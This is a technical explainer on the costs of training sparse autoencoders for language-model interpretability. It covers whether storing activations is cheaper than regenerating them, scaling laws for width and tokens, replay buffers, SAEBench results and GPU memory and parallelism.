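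*Llama Scope* also reports that data loading quickly becomes the main bottleneck. The formula shows why this can happen even on a single GPU. An Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020, performs about 10^14 FLOPs per second at a little under a third of its peak. At that rate, training a dictionary of 32,768 latents on 16-bit activations requires loading about 500 megabytes of activations per second.

Ordinary equipment can handle one run at either speed. A large hard drive holds about 24 TB and reads roughly 250 megabytes per second. Five of them can hold the activations for one site of Gemma 2 9B and, if they all read at once, almost keep up with training. Running several jobs together is harder, because five runs at different sparsity levels would need more than 5 GiB/s if each read its own copy of the data. A search over other settings would need still more.

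Google DeepMind ran shared servers for each combination of site and layer, so that several training jobs could use the same read from disk. Each server handled one continuous slice of the stored data and kept a number of batches in memory. Jobs requested batches from the servers, which kept reading new data from disk to replace the oldest. Jobs ran at different speeds because their dictionaries differed in width and some jobs crashed, so each job recorded which batches it had used. If a job fell behind, the servers could go through the data again and supply what it had missed. As a result, jobs didn't all train on the same data in the same order, which makes comparisons between them slightly less clean. Lieberum and colleagues thought the gain in efficiency was well worth it.

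The bottleneck depends heavily on the hardware. In one experiment, hobbyists saved 678 million activations from one layer of GPT-2 small to Amazon S3, a cloud storage service, and read them from a rented machine in the same region with a 16-gigabyte GPU. The GPU was the bottleneck. Training an ordinary TopK SAE with 24,576 latents used only about 50 megabytes of activations per second, which a single hard drive could have supplied.

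The developers then switched to an architecture that divides the latents into 32 groups and sends each activation to one group. The reading speed rose to about 550 megabytes per second, and training on 300 million activations took 26 minutes, not counting the time to generate them. Standard software for downloading from S3 reached only about 250 megabytes per second, so they wrote their own, which exceeded 1,000 megabytes per second by making many requests in parallel. Any method that reduces the arithmetic in SAE training increases the demand on storage in the same way.

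### Generating activations during training

On-the-fly generation removes the need for both disk space and disk speed. The *Llama Scope* team used a buffer, an area of memory that the language model fills and the SAE empties:

1. The language model runs over text and writes its activations into the buffer until the buffer is full.
2. The language model stops, and the SAE trains on activations drawn from the buffer in random order.
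3. When the SAE has used half the buffer, training stops and the language model fills the empty half with activations from new text.
4. The software shuffles the whole buffer, and training resumes.

Refilling the buffer when it is half empty mixes old activations with new ones. After many rounds, half of a full buffer comes from the latest refill, a quarter from the one before and an eighth from the one before that. This spreads neighbouring tokens over many training batches without shuffling the complete dataset. A buffer of a million activations from Llama 3.1 8B would take up about 8 gigabytes and match the size of the buckets in which Google DeepMind shuffled its stored data.

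Generating activations during training is slower because the GPU must also run the language model. A full forward pass through Llama 3.1 8B takes about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOPs per token, while training a dictionary of 32,768 latents takes 1.6 × 10^9. A GPU that does both for a single dictionary spends about 90% of its time on the language model, or 80% if the pass stops halfway through the layers. With a fast enough disk, training on saved activations would be five to ten times as quick. The language model also occupies about 16 gigabytes of GPU memory that a wider dictionary could otherwise use.

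Runs that don't share activations also repeat one another's forward passes. A group might train one dictionary at each of Llama 3.1 8B's 96 sites, running separate full forward passes over 240 million tokens for each dictionary. On a GPU with a peak of 10^15 FLOPs per second and 40% utilisation, these passes would take about 220 GPU-hours and cost a little under $700 at $3 an hour. That is little to pay to avoid storing almost 200 TB of activations, and stopping each pass at the layer needed would reduce the cost further.

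### Testing the claim that storage is cheaper

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They noted that the exact numbers depend on the model and infrastructure, but expected the relationship to hold in general. They didn't publish the prices they used, so the claim needs testing with public prices.

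The comparison below assumes GPU time costs $3 an hour, a rough mid-range price for renting an Nvidia H100, which peaks at about 10^15 FLOPs per second. At 40% utilisation, running eight billion tokens through Gemma 2 9B takes 92 GPU-hours and costs about $280. If only layer 20 is needed, each pass can stop halfway, which reduces the cost to $140.

Jon Toor of Cloudian, which sells storage systems and competes with Amazon, lists 2026 rates for S3's standard service in the eastern United States. A gigabyte costs 2.3 cents a month for the first 50 TB, 2.2 cents for the next 450 TB and 2.1 cents after that. AWS's *Amazon S3 Pricing* lists similar prices for the Beijing region, ¥0.181 to ¥0.195 per gigabyte, or 2.6 to 2.8 cents at seven yuan to the dollar.

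Suppose a terabyte of hard drive space costs $20 to buy and lasts five years, and that servers, electricity and spare drives double the cost. Storing a terabyte on owned drives then costs about 2 cents a day, compared with 75 cents on S3.

| | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20, one site | Gemma 2 9B, all 126 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the activations | 115 TB | 15,100 TB |
| Regenerating once | $140 | $280 |
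| S3 for 10 days | $860 | $106,000 |
| S3 for 100 days | $8,600 | $1,060,000 |
| Owned drives for 10 days | $25 | $3,300 |
| Owned drives for 100 days | $250 | $33,000 |

At cloud list prices, the claim is wrong by a wide margin. Storing one site costs as much as regenerating it after less than two days, six times as much after ten days, and about sixty times as much after a hundred days. A group would have to negotiate a discount of more than 98% for even ten days of storage to cost a tenth as much as regenerating the activations. The table also leaves out the charges for requests, retrieval and data transfer that AWS's *Amazon S3* mentions. Amazon's archive services cost less per gigabyte, but they are meant for data that customers rarely read, so they are a poor fit for training.

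With owned drives, the claim is roughly right for short periods. Storing layer 20's activations for ten days costs between a sixth and a fifth as much as regenerating them. For the last layer, which needs a full forward pass, the saving reaches the claimed factor of ten. But storing layer 20's activations becomes more expensive than regenerating them after about 55 days, well short of a hundred.

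These figures also assume that the group has other uses for the drives during the rest of the five years. A group that buys drives for a single project pays about $4,600 up front for one site of Gemma 2 9B, including servers and spares. The same money would pay for more than 30 new harvests of layer 20.

The right-hand column is less realistic, because it assumes that a single $280 pass can regenerate the activations for all 126 sites. At 40% utilisation, one GPU processes about 24,000 tokens per second. Saving the activations from every site would mean writing 45 gigabytes per second, which would take about 180 hard drives working in parallel. A group that doesn't save them has to train dictionaries for all 126 sites at once, which is no easier.

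A more practical plan is to run the text through the model once for each layer and train all of that layer's dictionaries together. For Gemma 2 9B, this takes 42 passes of eight billion tokens, which cost about $6,000 in total if each pass stops at its target layer. Storing the activations for the whole grid on S3 would cost more than that per day.

### When storage pays

Whether a group owns its disks makes the largest difference. Under the assumptions in the table, S3 costs about 34 times as much per terabyte as owned drives, partly because it keeps extra copies of the data. Activations hardly need those copies because the group can regenerate them. Owning GPUs instead of renting them saves proportionally much less. Google has its own data centres, and its internal prices for disks and chips may well have favoured storage, while a group that rents everything faces prices that favour regenerating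 activations.

Efficient harvesting also weakens the case for storing activations. Goodfire modified an inference server, a program that runs language models for many users at once, to copy activations to disk without delaying the model. On a machine with eight GPUs, it harvested activations from Kimi K2 Thinking for 14,000 tokens per second. Ten such machines processed three billion tokens in six hours, using about 480 GPU-hours, which would cost $1,400 at $3 per GPU-hour. Storing the compressed activations on S3 would cost $760 a month, so regenerating them once costs the same as storing them for 56 days.

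Goodfire estimates that a simpler method on the same machines would have taken close to a week and cost about $40,000. At that price, storing the activations on S3 for even a hundred days would cost a sixteenth as much as harvesting them again. Google DeepMind's claim is therefore correct for a large model and slow harvesting software. Google probably ran a 9B model much more efficiently than that, but utilisation well below 40% would make the comparison more favourable to its claim.

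Storage is a better choice for larger models, even when the software is equally good. A forward pass takes 2N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters, while the saved activation has only d numbers, so the time after which storage costs as much as generating the activations again is proportional to N / d. If depth and d grow in proportion, N / d grows as N^(2/3), so activations from a model with a thousand times the parameters could be worth storing for a hundred times as long. For a full forward pass and one site at 32-bit precision, the break-even time on S3 is a few hours for GPT-2 small and about three days for Gemma 2 9B.

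The 56 days for Kimi K2 Thinking overstate the effect of size. The model uses only about 32 billion of its parameters on each token, which accounts for a factor of about two over Gemma 2 9B. Storing 16-bit numbers and compressing them makes the files smaller, which contributes a factor of about 2.6. The rest comes from low utilisation, which was about 11% if the GPUs had the same peak speed as an H100.

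Generating activations again costs more with each additional run. If each of Google DeepMind's roughly ten runs for one site at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B generated its own activations, the model would have to process 60 billion tokens instead of eight billion. The extra 52 billion would cost about $900, the same as storing the activations for ten or eleven days on S3 or almost a year on owned drives. For a renter, storage therefore makes sense only if all ten runs can finish in under two weeks. If the ten dictionaries can train side by side on one pass, there is no need to pay for either storage or the extra generation.

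Training side by side requires knowing the settings in advance. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that knowing them would favour generating activations on the fly, as would slow disks or a hard limit on disk space. They wanted to vary sparsity independently of other settings and retrain dictionaries whenever they liked, and they found that stored activations made their research faster. This is a good reason for a laboratory still developing its methods to store activations, but a group applying published settings to a new model has less need to retrain.

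Stored activations are also useful after training. Anthropic reread its saved activations for a dataset of 100 million tokens to find the passages on which each latent was most active. But this takes far fewer activations than training does. For one site of Gemma 2 9B, 100 million activations take up 1.4 TB, which costs about $33 a month to store on S3.

A group with some disks of its own can also store one layer at a time, train that layer's dictionaries and then delete the data. Activations from the three sites in a layer of Gemma 2 9B take up 360 TB for eight billion tokens, or 180 TB at the 16-bit precision that the *Llama Scope* team used. Replay, which means training repeatedly on a smaller set of activations, could reduce this further. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) used it to cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with little loss of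 quality. If an eightfold reduction also works at this scale, one layer at 16-bit precision would fit on a single 24 TB drive.

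## How many tokens and latents a useful dictionary needs

The cost of a dictionary depends largely on its width and the number of training tokens, and groups have made very different choices about both. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a comparison of training methods, uses one billion tokens for dictionaries of 65,536 latents, a quarter of the number of tokens Google DeepMind used for its narrowest dictionaries. Experiments on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that a billion tokens is about enough for accurate reconstruction at that width, and that most of them can be repeats. It is much less clear that wider dictionaries are more useful.

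### OpenAI's scaling laws

Much of the early evidence comes from OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow. They divided the reconstruction loss by the loss from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

Their first experiment looked for the lowest error that a given amount of compute could buy, whether or not training had finished. For GPT-4, the results fit

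error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084,

where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. With a billionth of that compute, the error is about 0.41, and with a hundred-thousandth it is about 0.24. Ten times as much compute removes only 18% of the error above 0.09, and removing half of it takes about 3,800 times as much.

Gao and colleagues questioned choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction error. People train a language model for its predictions, but they train an SAE for its latents. They don't need the reconstructions, because they already have the original activations. A wider dictionary can also reach a lower error simply because there are more latents to choose from.

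They therefore also trained dictionaries until the error had almost stopped falling. From these runs, they estimated that the tokens needed grow roughly as M^0.65 on GPT-4 and M^0.6 on GPT-2 small, where M is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, doubling the number of latents requires about 1.6 times as many tokens and three times as much compute. In one set of runs, dictionaries of 2,048 latents converged after about a billion tokens, while dictionaries of 65,536 latents took between two and eight billion, depending on the learning rate.

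OpenAI's largest dictionary has 16 million latents, 256 times as many as the widest in that set. If the number of training tokens needed grows as M^0.65, where M is the number of latents, it would have needed 37 times as many tokens as that dictionary, or at least 74 billion. OpenAI trained it on 40 billion and did not have enough compute to train it to convergence.

A third experiment varied width and sparsity together. For dictionaries trained to convergence on GPT-4, the error follows

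error = A × M^−a + B,

where A, a and B all depend on K, the number of latents active on each token. With K at 32, a is 0.16 and B is 0.20. The formula gives an error of 0.51 for 16,384 latents, 0.42 for 131,072 and 0.36 for about a million. Each of those steps multiplies the width by eight and the compute by about 31, and the second step gains less than the first. Extra width can never remove B. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of it may be noise without any structure for a dictionary to learn.

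Reducing the error by allowing more active latents takes much less compute than widening the dictionary. A dictionary of 131,072 latents with K at 128 has an error of 0.34, lower than that of a million latents with K at 32, and raising K doesn't change the amount of arithmetic in dense training. However, a researcher then has four times as many active latents to interpret on every token. OpenAI fitted the formula at a single layer, as *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out, so the returns to width could differ elsewhere in the model.

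### Repeating the same activations

A token count can mean either the number of different activations in the training data or the total number the SAE trains on, counting repeats. The first determines how much disk space a group needs and how long it runs the language model, while the second determines how long it trains the SAE. Koriagin and colleagues varied the two separately.

In their main experiment, they trained BatchTopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK in which K is an average over a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. K was 32 throughout. They tried four widths, from about 16,000 to about 131,000 latents, and three training lengths of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats. For each combination of width and length they tried eight buffer sizes, which made 96 runs.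 The largest buffer held enough activations to avoid repeats, and the smallest held 1/128 of the total, so the SAE went through it 128 times.

Each SAE was scored by its explained variance on a million held-out tokens. SAEs trained with very small buffers did badly. After training on 128 million activations, counting repeats, a dictionary of 32,000 latents explained 58.7% of the variance when it saw the same million activations 128 times and 66.1% when every activation was new. Doubling the dictionary to 64,000 latents did not help when training repeated the same million activations, as it explained 58.6% of the variance.

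But explained variance soon stopped improving as the buffers grew. Koriagin and colleagues counted a buffer as large enough if its score was within 0.005 of the best for that width and training length. The table lists the best score, the smallest buffer that met this threshold, and the next size they tested.

| Latents | 128 million in total | 640 million in total | 1.28 billion in total |
|---|---|---|---|
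| 16,000 | 0.639 (8–16 million) | 0.652 (20–40 million) | 0.653 (20–40 million) |
| 32,000 | 0.661 (16–32 million) | 0.680 (40–80 million) | 0.681 (40–80 million) |
| 64,000 | 0.665 (16–32 million) | 0.700 (80–160 million) | 0.703 (80–160 million) |
| 128,000 | 0.673 (16–32 million) | 0.711 (80–160 million) | 0.720 (160–320 million) |

In the longest runs, the smallest sufficient buffer doubles whenever the width doubles, holding about 1,200 different activations per latent. For the three narrower widths, it is the same size whether training uses 640 million or 1.28 billion activations, so a group that trains for longer can repeat the buffer more often. Buffers of these sizes reduce storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

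The 40 million activations that are enough for a dictionary of 32,000 latents take up 0.33 TB at 16-bit precision, which fits on an ordinary solid-state drive. Storing 1.28 billion activations takes 10.5 TB. For all 96 of the model's sites, buffers with 40 million activations each would take up about 31 TB, instead of a petabyte with 1.28 billion each. This assumes that attention and MLP outputs behave like the residual stream, which the study didn't test.

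Reusing activations also saves compute, because the language model accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a single dictionary of this width. By the paper's formula, harvesting 40 million activations and training on them 32 times takes a little over a fifth as much arithmetic as harvesting 1.28 billion new ones. This is an estimate, because Koriagin and colleagues didn't time complete runs.

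### How much a repeated activation is worth

To describe the effect of repetition, Koriagin and colleagues adapted a formula from research on training language models with limited text. It converts a repeated buffer into an effective count, the number of new activations that would be worth as much. If the buffer holds U activations and the SAE sees each of them R more times after the first, then

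effective count = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))].

R* measures how quickly repeats lose their value. A repeat is worth nearly as much as a new activation when R is much smaller than R*. When R is much larger, further repeats add almost nothing, and the effective count levels off at U × (1 + R*).

The fitted R* falls as dictionaries get wider, from about 24 for 16,000 latents to about 16.7 for 32,000 and 8 for 128,000. If a dictionary with 32,000 latents trains on the same 40 million activations 32 times, R is 31. Then e^(−31/16.7) is about 0.16, the expression in brackets is 1 + 16.7 × 0.84, or 15.1, and the effective count is about 600 million, less than half of the 1.28 billion activations the SAE has processed. With a buffer of only 10 million, the effective count could never exceed 177 million, however long training continued.

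Losing half the value of the data sounds serious, but the effect on explained variance is tiny. The second part of the fitted law is

explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^−0.486 − 0.440 × N^−0.477,

where D is the width in thousands of latents and N is the effective count in millions. At 600 million, the last term is 0.021, and at 1.28 billion it is 0.015. Repetition therefore costs about 0.006 by the formula, slightly more than the 0.005 limit that this buffer met in the actual runs. The formula agreed with the measurements on the necessary buffer in six of the twelve combinations in the table and recommended the next size up in the other six, so its errors were at least on the safe side.

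The plateau also appeared at two other layers of Llama 3.1 8B, in three Qwen3 models, with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and on mathematical text and Python code. The buffer size varied. At a width of 32,000 and a total of 640 million activations, Python code needed 40 million different activations and mathematical text needed 80 million. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 had about as large an effect, doubling the buffer at most widths.

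The results are less certain for larger projects. Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting in the main grid once, at a single sparsity level, and their longest run was less than a third as long as the shortest in Gemma Scope. The savings should also shrink for very wide dictionaries. At 1,200 different activations per latent, OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents would need about 20 billion activations, half the number used to train it. This estimate extrapolates the rule to a dictionary 128 times wider than any in the study, but it gives no reason to expect a 64-fold saving at that scale.

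### Spending on width or on tokens

The same table can help a group decide how to split its budget between width and training length, because doubling either costs about the same once the activations are available. A dictionary of 64,000 latents explained 70.0% of the variance after 640 million activations. Training for twice as long raised this to 70.3%, while doubling the width raised it to 71.1%. For 32,000 latents, training for longer added less than 0.1 percentage points, while doubling the width added almost two.

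In very short runs, the order can change. With 128 million activations, a dictionary of 32,000 latents explained 66.1%. Making it four times as wide raised the score to 67.3%, while training it for five times as long instead raised it to 68.0%. At least for the widths in the study, adding tokens seems to be the better use of a training budget until a dictionary has had several hundred million of them, and adding width seems better after that.

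Anthropic's results are broadly similar. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) varied the number of latents and training steps on Claude 3 Sonnet, using a loss that combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, though they warned that this might change at larger scales.

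The last small gains probably take a large share of the tokens, which would reconcile these results with OpenAI's, where 65,536 latents needed at least two billion tokens to converge. Gao and colleagues wrote that in practice they would stop somewhere between the best use of compute and full convergence. In the replay study, doubling the training length from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens added only 0.0008 to the explained variance of the narrowest dictionaries. If Gemma 2 behaves like Llama, training on four billion tokens gave Google DeepMind very little extra accuracy at that width.

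### What SAEBench found

All of this assumes that accurate reconstruction is worth paying for, which Gao and colleagues give a reason to doubt. They note that an infinitely wide dictionary with only one latent active on each token could reconstruct every activation perfectly but would be of no interest, because it would have a separate latent for every possible activation. In their tests on GPT-2 small, however, wider dictionaries generally also did better on other measures, such as whether a single latent could detect a known concept.

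*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, gave a more mixed picture. The team trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the team aimed for six sparsity levels between 20 and 640 active latents. Every SAE trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Each run costs roughly a dollar in GPU time if runs share their activations, which is why a small group could train so many.

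The team scored them on eight measures and also tested Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents.

| Measure | What it tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text when it uses the reconstruction | Better with width |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict where it is active | Better with width |
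| Feature absorption | Whether a latent for a general concept misses some of its examples | Worse with width, though only slightly for one type |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can detect a known concept | Little difference between widths |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier relying on, say, gender to identify professions | Worse with width for most types |
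| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts alone | Worse with width in Gemma Scope |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact | Depends heavily on the layer |
| RAVEL | Whether changing one fact about a city or person leaves other facts alone | Generally better with more active latents |

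Extra width can do harm because it leaves more room for specific latents that can take over parts of general ones, a problem called feature absorption. For example, every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each concept activates both whenever the text mentions a pig. It can activate just one if the "pig" latent also carries the meaning of "mammal" and the "mammal" latent stays inactive. This improves sparsity, but a researcher who relies on the "mammal" latent will miss the mentions of pigs.

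Too little training is unlikely to fully explain why absorption was worse in the wider dictionaries. They were trained on the same number of tokens as the narrow ones, so they had fewer tokens per latent. But Google DeepMind trained its wider Gemma Scope dictionaries on more tokens than its narrow ones, and the results followed much the same pattern, with better reconstruction and interpretability but worse absorption.

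Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs with 16,000 latents at several points during training. On many measures, the SAEs had reached most of their final score after 50 million tokens, a tenth of the run. The team cautioned that small numerical gains could still matter in practice, especially for wider dictionaries. In the blog post announcing the benchmark's test version, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that progress levelled off at very different points on different measures. With longer training, interpretability scores kept rising on average, but absorption got worse.

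Koriagin and colleagues ran the same benchmark on 24 dictionaries from the replay study. Sparse probing scores hardly changed with buffer size. At the two larger dictionary widths they tested, interpretability scores levelled off only at 160 million distinct activations, two to four times the buffer they had chosen using explained variance, but the extra gains were small. Absorption did not improve steadily with more varied data, and at those two widths it rose. A group choosing a buffer by explained variance alone would miss these effects.

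### What a larger budget buys

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of SAEBench's eight measures at typical sparsity levels, although they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. They contain a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, so the smallest ones have to keep the general concepts. Unlike most other types, they also generally maintained or improved their scores as they became wider.

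Karvonen and colleagues concluded that gains on proxy measures such as reconstruction don't reliably carry over to practical tasks. For most SAE types, going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents cost 16 times as much and worsened disentanglement, the separation of one concept from another. Changing the training method improved disentanglement with the same width and tokens. A group with a limited budget should therefore choose a training method before paying for extra width.

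The value of width also depends on the task. Circuit analysis benefits from wider dictionaries because width reliably improves reconstruction, and anything a dictionary fails to reconstruct is missing from the trace. A narrow dictionary may be better for suppressing a common concept by hand, because there are fewer latents to find. In the 2024 tests, smaller SAEs were better at removing unwanted correlations when the team could change only a few latents, and wider ones had no clear advantage even when the team could change up to 500.

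These conclusions are not very firm. SAEs with the original ReLU design had the least absorption in the first version of the benchmark and the most in the second, after the team improved how it trained them. The team believes the first result came from the SAEs' many dead latents. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on correlation removal also didn't appear in Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues suspect is too small to represent the test concepts well enough.

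For general work on common concepts, about 65,000 latents and a billion tokens seem reasonable. Training with these settings takes a sixteenth of the compute of one of Gemma Scope's 131,000-latent dictionaries on the same model. Evidence for using many more latents or tokens has to come from concepts that these tests leave out.

### Rare concepts

SAEBench needs labelled examples, so it tests concepts such as languages, professions and the first letters of words, which are common enough for even a narrow dictionary to learn. A group may instead want to know whether a model represents a much rarer concept, such as a particular chemical or a small town.

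Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet provides the best evidence that rare concepts need wide dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about one million, four million and 34 million latents on the model's middle layer, and found that the rarer a concept was, the wider a dictionary had to be to include a latent for it. Claude could name all of London's boroughs when asked, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the widest dictionary.

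A buffer of activations that is large enough for good reconstruction may be far too small for learning rare concepts, and explained variance cannot reveal this. Suppose a concept appears once in every 100 million tokens. If tokens were independent, a buffer of 40 million activations would have a 67% chance of containing no example of it, and in that case repeating the buffer would not help. Training on 1.28 billion new activations would provide about 13 examples. The replay study's million-token test set would almost certainly contain none, so its scores would be the same whether or not the dictionary had learned the concept.

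However, 13 examples may also be too few to learn from. With a buffer of 40 million tokens and K at 32, the average latent in a dictionary of 32,000 is active about 39,000 times per pass. A group that wants rare concepts needs many more tokens as well as more latents, and both add to the cost.

Added latents may also be dead, meaning they do nothing. In Anthropic's dictionaries, about 2% of latents were dead at the smallest width, 35% at the middle one and 65% at the largest. Going from one million latents to 34 million therefore multiplied the number of working latents by 11 instead of 32. Better training methods, such as OpenAI's countermeasures against dead latents, can prevent much of this waste.

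More troublingly, the working latents may not represent new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analysed how an SAE should divide its latents among a model's concepts to minimise its training loss. If every concept is a single direction that is either present or absent, the loss is lowest when each of the most common concepts gets one latent. Adding latents then reveals rarer concepts, as advocates of wide dictionaries hope.

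Some concepts may instead vary continuously, like a position on a circle. An SAE can approximate a circle with four latents, and somewhat better with 24, each covering a shorter arc. If dividing a common concept more finely helps more than representing a rare one for the first time, new latents will go to the common concept. In one simulation with a single concept of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only three million concepts.

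Michaud and colleagues don't claim that SAEs trained on real language models waste latents by dividing up continuous concepts. Whether this happens depends on how quickly concepts become rarer and on the shape of the continuous ones, and neither is known. When the researchers let the points in their artificial data vary in distance from the centre as well as in direction, the SAEs stopped dividing the concept after a few latents. If real concepts resemble those, extra latents are less likely to be wasted.

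Rare latents may also be less dependable. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether separate training runs find the same features, reports that as dictionaries get larger, the chance of finding a feature again depends more strongly on how common it is. People who pay for a wide dictionary for its rare latents may therefore need a second training run to check that a latent reflects the model and not the first run's random starting point.

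Nobody knows how wide a complete dictionary would have to be. Readers in the online discussion *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* used rules of thumb to guess that a model with 70 billion parameters might have anywhere from 8.5 million to 500 million features. At the upper end, a dictionary for one site with activations of length 8,192 would have about eight trillion parameters. Training it on 40 billion tokens would take 2 × 10^24 FLOPs, more than four times the compute Google used to pretrain Gemma 2 9B.

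## Fitting wide dictionaries on a few GPUs

Memory limits a dictionary's width long before the dictionary reaches trillions of parameters. With ordinary software, an 80-gigabyte GPU can train a dictionary of 131,072 latents on an 8-billion-parameter language model, but not one with a million latents. Several methods raise that limit or reduce the computation, though most of the evidence for them comes from models with three billion parameters or fewer.

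### What has to fit on the card

A GPU that trains a dictionary has to hold four numbers for every parameter. One is the parameter itself, and another is its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the parameter did. The other two belong to Adam, the optimiser that most SAE projects use. Adam keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square, and uses them to decide how far to move the parameter. At 32-bit precision, four numbers take 16 bytes, so a dictionary with 2dM parameters needs

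16 × 2dM = 32dM bytes.

For Llama 3.1 8B, where d is 4,096, that is 128 kibibytes per latent.

Training also needs working memory. The encoder computes a value, called a pre-activation, for every latent on every token in a batch, then discards nearly all of them. The pre-activations fill a matrix with one row per token and one column per latent. For 4,096 tokens and 131,072 latents, this matrix takes up 2 GiB, and training software tends to keep several matrices of that size in memory at once.

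In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a report by chanind-goodfire from the company Goodfire, training 262,144 latents on Gemma 2 2B at full precision took up to 49.6 GiB of memory. Weights, gradients and optimiser values, which together take four numbers per parameter, account for 18 GiB of that. The remaining 31.6 GiB is almost eight times the size of the pre-activation matrix. A group that budgets only for the first 18 GiB would underestimate its needs by a factor of nearly three.

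The table applies the same pattern to Llama 3.1 8B. It assumes batches of 4,096 tokens, eight matrices of working memory, and 15 GiB for the language model's weights at 16-bit precision.

| Latents | Parameters | Weights, gradients and Adam | Working memory | Total with the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.27 billion | 4 GiB | 4 GiB | 23 GiB |
| 131,072 | 1.07 billion | 16 GiB | 16 GiB | 47 GiB |
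| 1,048,576 | 8.6 billion | 128 GiB | 128 GiB | 271 GiB |

An 80-gigabyte H100 has about 79 GiB of usable memory, so the two narrower dictionaries fit beside the language model. *Llama Scope* likewise reports that one A100 is enough to train SAEs on a model of this size. A dictionary of 262,144 latents would need about 79 GiB, leaving no margin. Smaller batches would reduce the working memory proportionally, but a million latents would still need 128 GiB for the weights, gradients and optimiser values alone.

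A GPU training a narrow dictionary has memory left for others. If several dictionaries train in turn on the same batch of text, they can share working memory, so each extra dictionary of 32,768 latents adds only 4 GiB. One GPU could hold about 15 of them beside the language model and train them all from a single forward pass per batch.

### Splitting the work between GPUs

With data parallelism, every GPU trains on its own share of each batch but must hold the whole dictionary in memory. The GPUs average their gradients at every step by exchanging 2dM numbers, which is 4 GiB for 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary server slot moves about 25 gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes 0.17 seconds, more than twice as long as one H100 at 40% utilisation would need for the arithmetic on 4,096 tokens.

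Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of the latents instead. Every GPU receives the whole batch, computes its own latents and builds its own part of the reconstruction. The GPUs add the parts together and compare the sum with the original activations. Each then has everything it needs to update its own slice. The sum contains only d numbers per token, or 64 MiB in the same example, and sharing the input activations takes about as much again. The gradients in data parallelism are larger than this sum by a factor of

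2M / batch size,

which is 64 for 131,072 latents and 512 for a million. The wider the dictionary, the more it pays to split it.

TopK SAEs need one more exchange between GPUs, because the K largest latents could be on any GPU. Gao and colleagues kept this exchange small by limiting each GPU to twice its proportional share of candidates. JumpReLU SAEs can avoid this step, since each latent has its own threshold. OpenAI split its dictionary of 16 million latents 512 ways, with about 32,000 in each slice.

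Other common ways to divide a language model between GPUs don't suit SAEs. Some place different layers on different GPUs, while others split the weights across GPUs and gather them one layer at a time. Both need many layers, but an SAE has only an encoder and a decoder. Gao and colleagues reduced communication relative to computation by using batches of 131,072 tokens, at least 32 times as large as in earlier work. With suitable settings, batch size had little effect on the final error of fully trained dictionaries.

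Google DeepMind used as much data parallelism as possible for its dictionaries of 16,384 latents and as much tensor parallelism as possible for all the others. Small dictionaries have small gradients, and the slow part of training them is moving activations onto the chips. Data parallelism speeds this up because each chip loads only part of the batch. The team recommends using just enough data parallelism for loading to take slightly less time than training, and splitting the dictionary across the remaining chips. McDougall and colleagues kept this arrangement for the single-layer dictionaries in the second suite.

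That advice assumes that activations come from disk. *Llama Scope* generated them during training and combined the two schemes. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the language model and fills its own activation buffer. At every training step, each GPU draws a small batch from its buffer, and the pooled batch goes through an SAE split across all the GPUs. This makes sense because the language model is slow but needs relatively little memory, while the SAE is fast but needs a lot.

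By the table's arithmetic, eight GPUs arranged this way could train a million latents on Llama 3.1 8B at full precision, each using about 47 GiB. The scheme is harder to use with larger language models. A copy of Gemma 2 27B takes 51 GiB, and a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision doesn't fit on an 80-gigabyte card.

A group training a suite of moderately wide dictionaries may not need to split any of them across GPUs. Dictionaries for different sites don't depend on each other, so each GPU can train its own set without exchanging data with the others.

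### Skipping the zeros

In a TopK SAE with 131,072 latents and K at 32, only about 0.02% of the latents are nonzero on each token. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels that compute only the products involving those latents, replacing the dense arithmetic in the decoder and most of the backward pass. The gradient of the bias that the SAE subtracts from its input takes little arithmetic once the software has summed over the batch. Only the encoder's forward pass remains dense, because it has to compute every latent to find the largest 32.

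This cuts the conventional 12dM operations per token to little more than 2dM, a factor of up to six. It shouldn't reduce quality, because the kernels compute the same result. Gao and colleagues give six as a theoretical limit and don't report a separate timing for the kernels. They say a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scale, but that figure covers all their engineering, including how they split the dictionary.

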